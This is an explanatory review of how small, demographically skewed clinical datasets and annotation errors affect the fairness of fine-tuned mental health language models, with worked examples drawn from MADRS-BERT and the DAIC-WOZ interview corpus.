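# Demographic gaps and annotation bias in small clinical datasets for mental health language models

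## Small clinical datasets and the language models trained on them

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Researchers adapt it for mental health by training it further on text from or about patients, paired with the answers it should produce, such as whether a patient is depressed, a severity score, or a set of symptoms. These clinical datasets are small, often covering a few dozen to a few hundred people, and tend to come from a single institution, which affects fairness as well as average accuracy. The resulting tool can work well for the patients who make up most of its training data and badly for others, and it can repeat the mistakes of whoever supplied the answers.

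The simplest of these tools return a yes or a no. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a model that recognised depression from people's diaries with 90% accuracy after Shin and colleagues trained it for the task. Other tools estimate severity, usually on a scale that clinicians already know. On the PHQ-8 questionnaire, people rate themselves on eight symptoms of depression, each from 0 to 3, and researchers commonly treat a total of 10 or more as depression. For the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a clinician interviews the person and then scores ten symptoms, such as poor sleep or suicidal thoughts, from 0 to 6 each.

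The system in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* estimates PHQ-8 totals from interview transcripts. In a test on 46 people, its average error was 2.9 points, enough to move someone with a true score of 8 across the cut-off. Extraction tools only mark the words that refer to a symptom. In *mhGPT*, Kim, Hwa and Rahman (2024) trained one to find terms related to postpartum depression in threads from the parenting site BabyCenter.

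### How fine-tuning works

This further training is called fine-tuning. It starts from a base model, a general language model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) already capture much about how a language works. Each example in the dataset consists of a text and a label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce. The person or program that assigns the label is called the annotator.

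Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, give a recipe that is easy to follow step by step. Their base model was a German version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with 110 million weights. Each example was a short stretch of a MADRS interview, say a question about sleep and the patient's reply, with a score from 0 to 6 as its label. The base model converts the passage into a list of numbers, h, and a small added layer turns that list into a predicted score:

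predicted score = w · h + b

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Here it is the squared difference between prediction and label. If the label is 4 and the model predicts 1, the loss is 9; a prediction of 3 would bring it down to 1. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

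new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In the example, the gradient for b is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, so b rises and the next prediction for this passage is slightly higher. Weber and colleagues averaged the loss over four passages at a time and went through about 993 training passages up to 15 times, with roughly 250 updates per pass. Their software also rescales the steps, but the principle is the same. The procedure measures error only against the annotator's label, so an incorrect score affects the weights as much as a correct one.

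Before fine-tuning, the model gave every passage a score of 0. Weber and colleagues report a 75% reduction in errors from that baseline, but it was easy to improve on because the added layer started with random weights. Always predicting the average score for the symptom is a better baseline. It gave an average error of 1.70 points, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned model.

Weber and colleagues changed all of the model's weights. Another approach, which takes less computation, freezes most of them and trains a small addition. In LoRA, a popular version, the addition to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. Kim and colleagues used thin matrices of rank 64 in a model whose internal representations are 3,072 numbers long. For a 3,072-by-3,072 weight matrix, this means training about 393,000 numbers instead of the 9.4 million in full fine-tuning. The model still overfitted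 rapidly, memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones, so they added random noise to the input representations to counter this. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, warn more generally that fine-tuning can worsen the biases of a dataset and make a model perform worse on people or settings unlike those it was trained on.

### Why the datasets stay small

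Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 datasets in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* and found that most were small, often with fewer than 200 participants. One collection of speech from people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers has 14 participants, and a German one on post-traumatic stress has 15. The large exceptions, such as the health records of a million American university students, come from routine care, while datasets that require researchers to meet with each participant stay small.

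These datasets are small partly because labeling them takes so much work. In the study by Weber and colleagues, the interviewer and a second researcher rated each interview independently and then discussed it. If their ratings differed by more than one point on a symptom or four points on the total, they agreed on a joint score. Staff also corrected the automatic transcripts and divided them by hand into one passage per symptom. *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* points out another obstacle, which is that a clinician's report exists only for people who have access to care.

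Privacy also limits access to clinical data. Mandal and colleagues point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which strictly limit the use and sharing of health information. Public release also requires participants' explicit consent, and they have good reason to hesitate because a voice or face can identify them even after researchers remove their names. Most of the datasets in the review therefore remain private to the institutions that collected them. Weber and colleagues published their code, their model's weights and a set of invented interviews, but could not share the real transcripts.

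Two hospitals with sixty patients each therefore tend to end up with two separate datasets of sixty. Mandal and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still leak private information, and adding noise to hide it often degrades performance on small clinical datasets. Conversations are even scarcer. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) attributes the shortage of public dialogues to privacy and consent, and its benchmark relies partly on AI-generated ones.

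The same constraints affect the choice of model. Sending patient text to a company's servers is itself a privacy risk, and *Beyond Scale* (2025) argues for small language models that run on a local device. This risk is probably one reason models of BERT's size remain common in the field, although much stronger ones are available over the internet.

### Interviews, health records and social media posts

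Clinical text comes mainly from interviews and health records. In an interview study, everyone answers similar questions, and researchers can collect a PHQ-8 or MADRS score at about the same time, so the score reflects the person's symptoms around the time of the interview. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, for example, participants spoke to an animated interviewer controlled by a hidden person. But such studies rely on small groups of volunteers in an artificial setting. *Large Language Models for Depression Detection* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that public depression datasets often come from controlled laboratory conditions that differ substantially from clinics.

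Health records cover more patients and reflect ordinary care, but they leave out people who never reached a clinic. Clinicians also write much of the text and choose which of the patient's remarks to include, so any bias in their notes becomes part of the model's input.

Social media posts are far easier to obtain than clinical data, and two thirds of the 201 studies that Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* used them. The posts come without a clinician's assessment, so researchers usually infer the label from online behaviour, as they did in 104 of the 136 studies covered by He, He and Liu (2026) in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*. A typical rule counts users as depressed if they have written that they received a diagnosis of depression. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and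 non-specific predictions* objects that people who announce a diagnosis are probably not the undiagnosed people whom a screening tool should find. It adds that they may also post more about their condition, which makes the task partly circular because the model detects the same kind of statements that were used to label them.

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, measured how these shortcuts affect performance. They trained four classifiers, simpler than today's language models, to recognise schizophrenia from posts. Three learned from Twitter users with an inferred label and one from diagnosed patients, each alongside a comparison group. The team then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen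 healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Basis of the schizophrenia label | People with that label in training | AUC on similar users | AUC on diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announces a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announces a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

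The classifier trained on followers of a support organisation had the most training data and scored best on its own kind of user, but it did worst on patients. Such followers include relatives, professionals and campaigners, and the classifier treated the word "health" in a post as a sign of illness. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test involved only 29 people. The comparison is also confounded by platform, since 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook and the classifier trained on patients was therefore tested on the platform it was trained on. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two platforms was similar, but only with a coarse overall measure. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, the result is a reason not to replace a small clinical dataset with a large convenient one.

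### Counting errors in two groups

A subgroup is the set of people in a dataset who share a demographic attribute, such as being over 65, or a combination of attributes. Suppose that a model has assessed two subgroups of 50 people each, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, and the model says so | 16 | 5 |
| Depressed, but the model misses it | 4 | 5 |
| Not depressed, but the model says depressed | 3 | 2 |
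| Not depressed, and the model says so | 27 | 38 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, which is 20 of 50 people in group A (40%) and 10 of 50 in group B (20%). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model identifies, which is 16 of 20 in group A (80%) and 5 of 10 in group B (50%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model classifies as not having it, which is 27 of 30 in group A (90%) and 38 of 40 in group B (95%).

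The difference doesn't show up in plain accuracy. The model is right about 43 people in each group, or 86%, because group B has more healthy people, whom the model usually classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% for group A and 72.5% for group B. A model that called everybody healthy would have an accuracy of 80% in group B but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level.

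*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a fairness criterion called equalized odds, which requires a model's output to be independent of group membership among people with the same true answer. For a yes-or-no task, this means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates (1 minus specificity) across groups. The invented model meets neither condition, with sensitivities of 80% and 50% and false positive rates of 10% and 5%.

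A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds, even when base rates differ. This is an advantage over simply requiring a model to flag the same share of each group, which a perfect model would fail to do here because it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B. But a model that flags nobody also satisfies equalized odds, so the criterion means little unless sensitivity is reported too. Hardt and colleagues also assume enough data to know a model's error rates almost exactly, but in group B, one more correct answer about a depressed person would raise sensitivity by ten percentage points.

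All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. In the table, "depressed" means labeled as depressed by an annotator or on the basis of a questionnaire.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Researchers in this field use the word "bias" for several different faults, which often occur together but need not.

A sample is skewed when its make-up differs from that of the population the model should serve. Representativeness is how closely the two match. Suppose a dataset has 90 women and 10 men, but half the patients at the clinic that will use the model are men. If the labels are right, and men and women there talk about depression in the same way, the model can learn from the women what it needs for the men. Its sensitivity can then be equal for both despite the badly skewed sample.

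Label bias means labelling errors whose frequency or direction differs between subgroups. For example, even in a sample that matches the clinic's patients exactly, annotators who see each patient's sex on file may underrate depression in men. If the transcripts contain no clues to a patient's sex, a model that receives only the transcripts cannot reproduce the annotators' distinction, so it treats depressed men and women alike. It will still look unfair when tested against the same labels, because depressed men whom it flags but the annotators missed will count as false positives.

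A model can also perform worse for one group because that group's transcripts contain less evidence. For example, if older patients answer in a few words and younger patients answer at length, sensitivity will be lower for the older patients even if the sample is representative, the labels are correct and the base model has no stereotypes about age.

Finally, a base model can retain prejudices from its original training text. Bleuze and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave fictional patients unjustifiably different diagnoses and treatment plans depending on their ethnicity or gender. Weber and colleagues suspect that their base model may favour Western, educated and wealthy populations, though they did not test for it. Such a prejudice does not always affect the task at hand. For example, a base model might associate certain surnames with psychosis and still score sleep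 problems equally well for everyone, provided that the transcripts contain no names and the sample and labels are sound.

Skewed samples and skewed labels need different repairs. Researchers can find a skewed sample by counting the participants in each group, and can correct it by recruiting more widely. Finding skewed labels requires an independent assessment of the same patients, and recruiting more people will not help if the same annotators keep rating the same way.

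## Who is recruited and who is missing

To enter a clinical dataset, people must reach a service or see an advertisement, meet the study's eligibility criteria, speak its language, agree to be recorded and produce a usable recording. Each step may let through more people from one group than from another, and the effects multiply.

### From a population to a dataset

Access to care is usually the first filter on who is recruited. Menne, Schwed and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in PTSD speech biomarkers assessed by virtual agent-induced conversations*, cite an estimate that only 35% of people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) seek treatment, often after a delay. A dataset from a PTSD clinic therefore leaves out most people with the disorder. That may be acceptable for a tool that tracks symptoms during treatment, since its users will also have sought care, but it is a serious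 gap for a screening tool.

The choice of site narrows the group further. Psychiatric hospitals treat more severe illness than family doctors do, and veterans' facilities in the United States treat mostly men. Researchers then apply eligibility rules, often for reasons unrelated to language models, such as participants' safety. If a study excludes people over 65, no later adjustment to the training can supply what they would have said.

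Interview studies also commonly require fluency in the interview language. This excludes some migrants, and the members of a linguistic minority who do qualify may be those whose speech is closest to the majority's. Participant counts by ethnicity can look adequate without revealing this. The need for consent also affects who takes part, because people who distrust hospitals, or who fear losing a job over a psychiatric record, have more reason to refuse a recording.

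Finally, researchers exclude some of the people they have recorded. In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) kept 180 of the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ after removing sessions with missing audio, incomplete transcripts or failed face tracking. Their system analysed faces and voices as well as words, so a fault in the face tracking could exclude a person whose transcript was fine. Menne and colleagues dropped every participant who had even one speech measurement more than five standard deviations from the average. This rule catches faulty recordings, but it can also remove people who speak differently from the rest of the sample.

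To see how the filters combine, suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups have the same condition, and that these invented numbers remain after each step:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Receive care at the study's site | 400 | 300 |
| Meet the eligibility and language rules | 320 | 180 |
| Agree to take part | 160 | 72 |
| Leave a usable recording | 152 | 65 |

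Group B makes up 50% of the people with the condition but 30% of the dataset, even though its pass rate at every step was at least three quarters of group A's. If a study publishes only the last row, readers can't tell at which steps group B's share fell.

### MADRS-BERT: 44 patients from one hospital

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned a German model, MADRS-BERT, on a dataset whose eligibility criteria came mostly from a larger study at the Psychiatric University Hospital Zurich on predicting suicidal thoughts and behaviour after patients leave the hospital. Participants had to be 18 to 65 years old, fluent in German or Swiss German, and have current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The study excluded people with cognitive impairment due to acute psychosis, an intellectual disability or dementia. It also excluded people who were aggressive or violent towards themselves or others, who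 were pregnant or breastfeeding, or who were undergoing electroconvulsive therapy, which is used mainly for severe depression.

These rules suit a study of suicide risk better than a general tool for rating depression. They leave out depressed people who have never had suicidal thoughts, much of the depression around childbirth, and some of the most severely ill patients.

The schedule was demanding too. An earlier version of the article, *Towards Precision Psychiatry* by Weber, Deperrois and colleagues, describes a full day of assessment before discharge, with questionnaires, the MADRS interview, a recording of brain activity and interviews about memories. At home, patients received questionnaires through an app five times a day during the first and fourth weeks, then returned to the hospital to repeat the assessment. By December 2024, 66 patients had enrolled. The dataset contains 65 interviews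 from 44 patients, of whom 21 gave two and 23 gave one. The article does not explain the difference between 66 and 44 or report how many patients declined to take part.

The supplement to the earlier version lists every patient's age, gender, diagnoses and medication. There were 27 women, 15 men and 2 non-binary people, with a mean age of 36. Sorting the list by age gives a more detailed picture:

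| Age | Women | Men | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 35–49 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 50–65 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

More than half of the patients were under 35, and only three were men of 50 or over. Thirty-two patients were diagnosed with a depressive episode or recurrent depression. Most of the others had conditions such as PTSD or bipolar disorder, and three had no diagnosis listed. The supplement does not report ethnicity, migration or education, so immigrants to Zurich could be well represented among these German speakers or almost absent.

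Some severity scores were rare in the real interviews, so Weber and colleagues added 61 synthetic ones, which they wrote by hand or generated with ChatGPT-4o and then revised. The timing of recruitment is a likely cause of the gaps, because patients gave their first interview shortly before discharge and any second one four to five weeks later, and few people are at their worst at either point. The synthetic interviews were meant to fill gaps in the range of scores, and they add no real patients of any age or background.

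On this mixture of real and synthetic interviews, the model's average error ranged from 0.7 points for inner tension to 1.0 for emotional numbness. Depending on the symptom, it gave the exact score for 35 to 49% of passages and came within one point for 79 to 88%. Weber and colleagues also tested real interviews alone but put those results in the supplementary material, so the figures in the abstract are based partly on synthetic interviews.

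They did not break down any of these errors by group, and they acknowledge that their analyses left out gender, age, and social and cultural differences. They had the information to compare women with men, or patients under 35 with older patients. With 15 men, the gender comparison would have been imprecise, but it could have revealed a very large gap.

The test was probably also somewhat too easy. Weber and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the model on each part in turn after training it on the other four. They did not keep each patient's interviews in the same part. If whole interviews were assigned to the parts at random, a patient's two interviews would land in different parts about four times in five. For around 17 of the 21 patients with two interviews, the model would then have been tested on one interview after training on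 the other.

Weber and colleagues consider the problem small because the interviews took place weeks apart, reflected different clinical states and dealt with symptoms more than life stories. This makes memorisation less likely. But a patient's vocabulary, dialect and habit of playing down symptoms can easily last for a month, and the model would have no earlier interview from a new patient.

The same limitation applies to their check on whether the dataset was large enough. They trained the model on growing fractions of the data and found that accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off for most symptoms at roughly 50 to 80% of it. More interviews of the same kind might therefore add little. But the test passages came from the same pool of patients and synthetic interviews, so the check didn't measure what interviews with older people or non-native speakers would add.

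Weber and colleagues think the model could be useful in low-resource settings and for monitoring depression in everyday life. But its data came from patients who had all stayed in a psychiatric hospital in one of the world's richest cities and were well enough to complete a full day of tests.

### DAIC-WOZ: volunteers from Los Angeles

DAIC-WOZ, the collection of interviews with an animated interviewer, began as part of an effort to automate that interviewer. It belongs to a larger corpus of interviews with both distressed and non-distressed people, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. According to *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, the participants came from the general public and from US veterans living in Greater Los Angeles.

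Menne and colleagues report that recruiters advertised on the classifieds website Craigslist and worked on site at a veterans' facility in Southern California. Patients had to be 18 to 65 years old, speak fluent English and have an earlier diagnosis of PTSD or major depression. The researchers matched healthy participants to them by age and sex. Requiring a diagnosis excluded people who lacked the access to care needed to get one, even if they answered an advertisement.

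The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT) distributes the corpus. According to its *DAIC-WOZ Database* page, the corpus contains 189 sessions averaging 16 minutes. The participants' consent allows the institute to share them only with academic and other non-profit researchers, which excludes companies building commercial tools.

Many researchers use DAIC-WOZ as a standard test, but they disagree about who is in it. *Automatic depression severity assessment with deep learning using parameter-efficient tuning* (Lau, Zhu and Chan, 2023) gives the usual split of 107 people for training, 35 for validation (checking the model during development) and 47 for the final test. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) counts women and men in the training set, while *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*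 (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) counts them in almost the whole corpus.

| Source of the count | People counted | Women | Men | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* | 107 (training set) | 44 | 63 | 31 |
| *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* | 186 | 84 | 102 | – |
| Junias and colleagues | 186 | 85 | 101 | 42 |
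| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti | 180 | – | – | 56 |

Junias and colleagues report reaching a total of 186 by removing three people whose gender was missing, whereas *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* reached the same total by removing three whose transcripts lacked the interviewer's words. The official documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, supports the second account because it identifies three such transcripts and lists gender among the contents of all three data files.

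The number of depressed people is harder to reconcile. Junias and colleagues count 42, while Hamza-Cherif and Settouti count 56 in a smaller sample. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* reports 43 in the training and validation sets alone. The test set file in the original release had no PHQ-8 scores, so Junias and colleagues may have counted people without a score as not depressed, which would be a serious labelling error.

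The figures for race and ethnicity are even less certain. Junias and colleagues report that 184 people remained after they excluded those with no recorded race, and they give pairs of numbers for three groups: 9/51 for African American participants, 3/28 for Hispanic and 21/78 for White. If the second number in each pair is the group's total, the three groups add up to 157, which is 27 short of 184. If it is the number without depression, they add up to 190, more than the entire corpus. Either way, only three Hispanic participants had depression. The data files in USC ICT's documentation include gender but not race or ethnicity, so researchers with only those files cannot check the figures.

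Subgroups within a diagnosis are also small, and they can differ in more than one way. Menne and colleagues identified 31 people with PTSD in the corpus, 13 of them women. The women were older on average (45 versus 35) and reported more severe symptoms than the men. An apparent sex difference in a sample like this may therefore reflect age or symptom severity. Menne and colleagues adjusted their analysis for age, but such an adjustment is rough with only 31 people.

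An extended version of the corpus adds 86 people who spoke to a fully automated interviewer. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* uses them as a second test and reports an average error of 2.86 points, about the same as in its first test. Only 19 of the 86 were women, so the result is much better evidence about men than about women. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti rightly treat tests on these people as generalisation within one family of data, since the extension shares so much of the original setting. According to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database* manual, the extended version's training, validation and test sets preserve the mix of ages, genders and PHQ-8 scores, but the manual does not mention ethnicity.

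### Representative of whom?

Women make up about 45% of DAIC-WOZ, which looks close to balanced. Whether it is depends on the target population. For a model that should recognise depression, the make-up of the depressed participants matters most, and depression is more common among women. If researchers know each group's share of the population and its base rate, they can calculate its expected share among patients:

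group's share of patients = (its share of the population × its base rate) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose that a population has equal numbers of women and men, and that depression is 1.86 times as common in women. If the base rate in men is b, the women's share of depressed people is

(0.5 × 1.86b) ÷ (0.5 × 1.86b + 0.5 × b) = 1.86 ÷ 2.86 = 65%

The value of b cancels out, so only the ratio between the base rates matters. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of the 31 depressed people (55%) are women. In that set, 39% of the women and 22% of the men count as depressed, a ratio of 1.74, which is close to the one in the example. The shortfall comes mainly from recruiting fewer women (44) than men (63).

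A screening study needs a second target, for the percentage of women among people without depression, because specificity is measured on them. If 9.3% of women and 5% of men are depressed, women make up 65% of the people with depression but 49% of those without it. A sample with the same percentage of women in both groups therefore cannot match both targets.

Whether women are underrepresented in a dataset can depend on the population the tool is for. Menne and colleagues write that women are two to three times as likely as men to develop PTSD after a traumatic experience. If equal numbers of women and men have such experiences, women should make up 67 to 75% of people with PTSD. If the tool is for veterans, and nine in ten of them are men, the same ratios give women a share of only 18 to 25%. In DAIC-WOZ, which mixes volunteers from Craigslist with veterans, 13 of the 31 people with PTSD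 are women. That is 42%, which is too low for the general public and too high for veterans.

Similarly, Hispanic participants make up 15 to 17% of the 184 people Junias and colleagues describe, depending on how one reads their counts, while nearly half of Los Angeles County residents are Hispanic. Some of those residents do not speak fluent English, so a smaller share would be appropriate for a tool that only English speakers will use, but the tool's description should then include that limit.

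Lau and colleagues consider it an advantage that most people in DAIC-WOZ have low PHQ-8 scores, as most people in the real world do. But a dataset can match the population on severity and still match it poorly on gender or ethnicity. In MADRS-BERT's dataset, 61% of the patients are women, close to the 65% in the worked example. This similarity means little, because the dataset should be compared with people who enter a Zurich hospital and have had suicidal thoughts, and their base rates may be quite different.

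The formula also depends on unbiased base rates. If they come from treatment records, and depressed men seek treatment less often than depressed women, the target for men will be too low. The sample will then reproduce the access-to-care filter that researchers designed it to avoid.

### Proportional samples and deliberate over-sampling

Recruiting each group in proportion to its share of the target population is not always the best plan. A group that makes up 5% of patients will contribute about five people to a proportional sample of 100. To include 30 people from that group, researchers would need a proportional sample of 600, which is more than most interview studies can recruit. They can instead over-sample the group, for example by recruiting 30 people from it and 70 from the rest of the population.

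Over-sampling distorts any simple average over the dataset, but weighting can correct this. Suppose that a model's sensitivity is 80% for the majority and 60% for the group that makes up 5% of patients. In a test sample with equal numbers of depressed people from each, the plain average is 70%. Weighting each figure by its share of the target population gives the correct answer:

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

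Oversampling smaller groups makes the estimate for the majority less precise, because fewer of its members take part. Weighting the results to match the population also requires knowing each group's true share, whereas a proportional sample would already reflect those shares.

A proportional sample is therefore better when researchers need a single overall figure or have good reason to think the groups do not differ. Over-sampling is better when they need to know whether the tool works for a small group, or when they expect it to work badly there, as *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) found for people of colour on Twitter. In the example, if sensitivity in the small group fell from 60% to 40%, the overall figure would fall only from 79% to 78%.

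Researchers can try to balance a dataset after collecting it, but only by discarding or reusing participants' data. Junias and colleagues wanted equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men. The smallest of the four groups had 19 people, so they cut the others to 19 and used 76 of their 186 participants at a time. They did not try to balance by race and ethnicity because the resulting sets would have been too small. Only three Hispanic participants were depressed, so equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people from three ethnic groups would have left 18 people.

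It is also difficult to recruit enough people who both belong to a given group and have the condition. If 3 in 28 Hispanic volunteers are depressed, as in the corpus, researchers would have to interview about 177 Hispanic people to find 19 with depression, almost as many people as in all of DAIC-WOZ. Screening volunteers with a short questionnaire first would avoid most of these interviews.

No small study can recruit enough people for every combination of attributes. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 subgroups, and 30 depressed people in each would mean 720 interviews before adding anyone without depression. Researchers have to decide in advance which groups matter most for the tool's intended use, preferably using evidence about where similar models have failed.

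Over-sampling also does not remove the other filters. Recruiting another hundred Hispanic participants through English-language advertisements would make results for English-speaking Hispanic people more reliable but add nobody who speaks only Spanish. Including those people would require Spanish-speaking interviewers, a Spanish version of the questionnaire and a base model that handles Spanish well.

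## How fine-tuning turns a small subgroup into errors

Fine-tuning lowers the average loss over a whole dataset. A subgroup of three people barely affects that average, so a model can keep improving by this measure while it stays wrong about all three.

### The loss as a weighted sum

If each person contributes one example, the average loss over n people is a sum with one term per subgroup:

average loss = (n₁ ÷ n) × L₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × L₂ + …

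Here n₁ is the number of people in the first subgroup and L₁ is their average loss. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) splits a model's expected error in a population the same way, weighting each group by its share of the population. Plain fine-tuning instead weights each group by its share of the dataset, regardless of the mix of patients at the clinic.

Junias and colleagues sorted roughly 184 people from DAIC-WOZ by race and ethnicity. Three were both Hispanic and depressed, so together they have 1.6% of the weight in the average loss. Yes-or-no tasks usually use cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(the probability the model gives to the correct label). Suppose a model gives every depressed person a 25% probability of depression. Raising this to 50% for the three depressed Hispanic participants would lower the average loss by 0.011, the same as raising it to just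 27.6% for the 21 depressed White participants. If the two improvements require opposite changes to the model's parameters, fine-tuning usually favors the larger group.

A group's influence on training also depends on how much its members talk. Junias and colleagues cut each transcript into overlapping windows of 300 words and trained on the windows, so talkative participants supplied more examples than terse ones. DAIC-WOZ interviews last from 7 to 35 minutes. Unless the training corrects for length, a group whose members give short answers has even less influence than its headcount alone would give it.

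The three people have a weight of only 1.6%, but they can account for a much larger share of the loss. Late in training, the model may have an average loss of 0.1 on the other 181 people and still give these three only a 10% probability of depression, which is a loss of 2.3 each. They then account for more than a quarter of the total, so fitting them can lower the loss considerably, but the way the model fits them is a problem.

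### A rare group with a rare label

A model with 110 million weights can fit the labels of three people without learning anything that applies to a fourth. If one mentions a custody hearing and another a night shift, the model can link those topics to depression. Once it assigns a 99% probability to the correct label for each person, their loss is about 0.01 and their gradients are close to zero, so further training does little to replace the accidental clues with better ones.

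In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) call this kind of error "variance", meaning the part that arises because a different random sample would have produced a different model. With three other depressed Hispanic volunteers in the sample, the model might have relied on entirely different topics.

If there are 28 Hispanic participants, they make up 15% of the sample, and 11% of them (3 people) count as depressed. Depressed Hispanic participants are therefore 1.6% of the sample. The other 25 also push the model toward errors, because a model that treated any sign of a Hispanic background as evidence against depression would be right about 25 of the 28, or 89%.

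Junias and colleagues fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with extra training on mental health text, and tested it by five-fold cross-validation. A model tested on one of the three had therefore trained on at most the other two. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o-mini, a general OpenAI model, with a single labelled interview and no fine-tuning.

| Participants | Mental-RoBERTa, sensitivity | Mental-RoBERTa, balanced accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy |
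|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 75% | 66% |
| African American | 46% | 71% | 84% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 50% | 69% |

The fine-tuned model missed all three depressed Hispanic participants. Its balanced accuracy of 50% means it classified every Hispanic participant as not depressed, although the article's error analysis describes one it wrongly flagged, perhaps in another run. Chance alone could explain the three misses, though this isn't very likely, since a model with 71% sensitivity would miss all three about 2.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's better result suggests that the interviews contained usable signs of depression, but it can't show that fine-tuning caused the failure, because the two models also differ in size and original training. When Junias and colleagues changed the loss to focus on the worst-served group, Mental-RoBERTa flagged most of the depressed Hispanic participants, along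 with many who were not depressed.

New counts also strengthen the suspicion that Junias and colleagues treated the test participants as not depressed. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts 24 depressed women and 19 depressed men without the test set, which has 14 more depressed participants. Junias and colleagues report nearly the same totals, 23 and 19. If they did treat the test participants this way, their model learned from depressed people labeled as not depressed, and some of the Hispanic participants counted as correctly classified may have been depressed.

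A similar failure occurred in a study that used a much larger dataset and no language model. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* used records of children across Wales, and its model identified none of the Black children who had a mental health diagnosis.

### What the base model contributes

When the fine-tuning data contain little about a group, the model's output for its members depends mostly on patterns from other groups and on what the base model already encodes. This can work well if the base model represents depressed people similarly across groups, because what the model learns from one group can then apply to another.

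In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each attribute, such as age, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The share made no difference for some attributes, and a model was equally accurate on X-rays of older patients whether or not it had trained on any. It did affect accuracy for other attributes. For example, accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had none from that source.

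The best predictor was how differently the base model represented two groups with the same label. Alloula and colleagues proved a limit for the case where only the final layer changes. If two training sets differ only in their mix of groups, then

difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

The distance ε is 0 if the base model's representations of the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix could alter a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

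In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of image raised accuracy by two to three points. None of this work involved mental health, and demographic groups may differ more in their speech than in their X-rays. The effect was also up to ten times as strong when Alloula and colleagues trained all the weights, which is how Weber and colleagues trained MADRS-BERT. Researchers most need estimates of ε for small groups, but those estimates are the least reliable.

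The base model can also be biased before fine-tuning. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Rickman, who changed only the gendered words in 617 care records and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the same facts in more emotional terms for women, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. Fine-tuning on a few patients from one group provides little evidence to correct such a bias.

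*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the base model's part in depression rating. The researchers used recordings averaging about 30 words from participants in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. They processed the transcripts with seven language models whose weights were fixed, and trained only a small classifier on top. Each experiment used 208 recordings, which were balanced by severity, age and gender in the main comparison.

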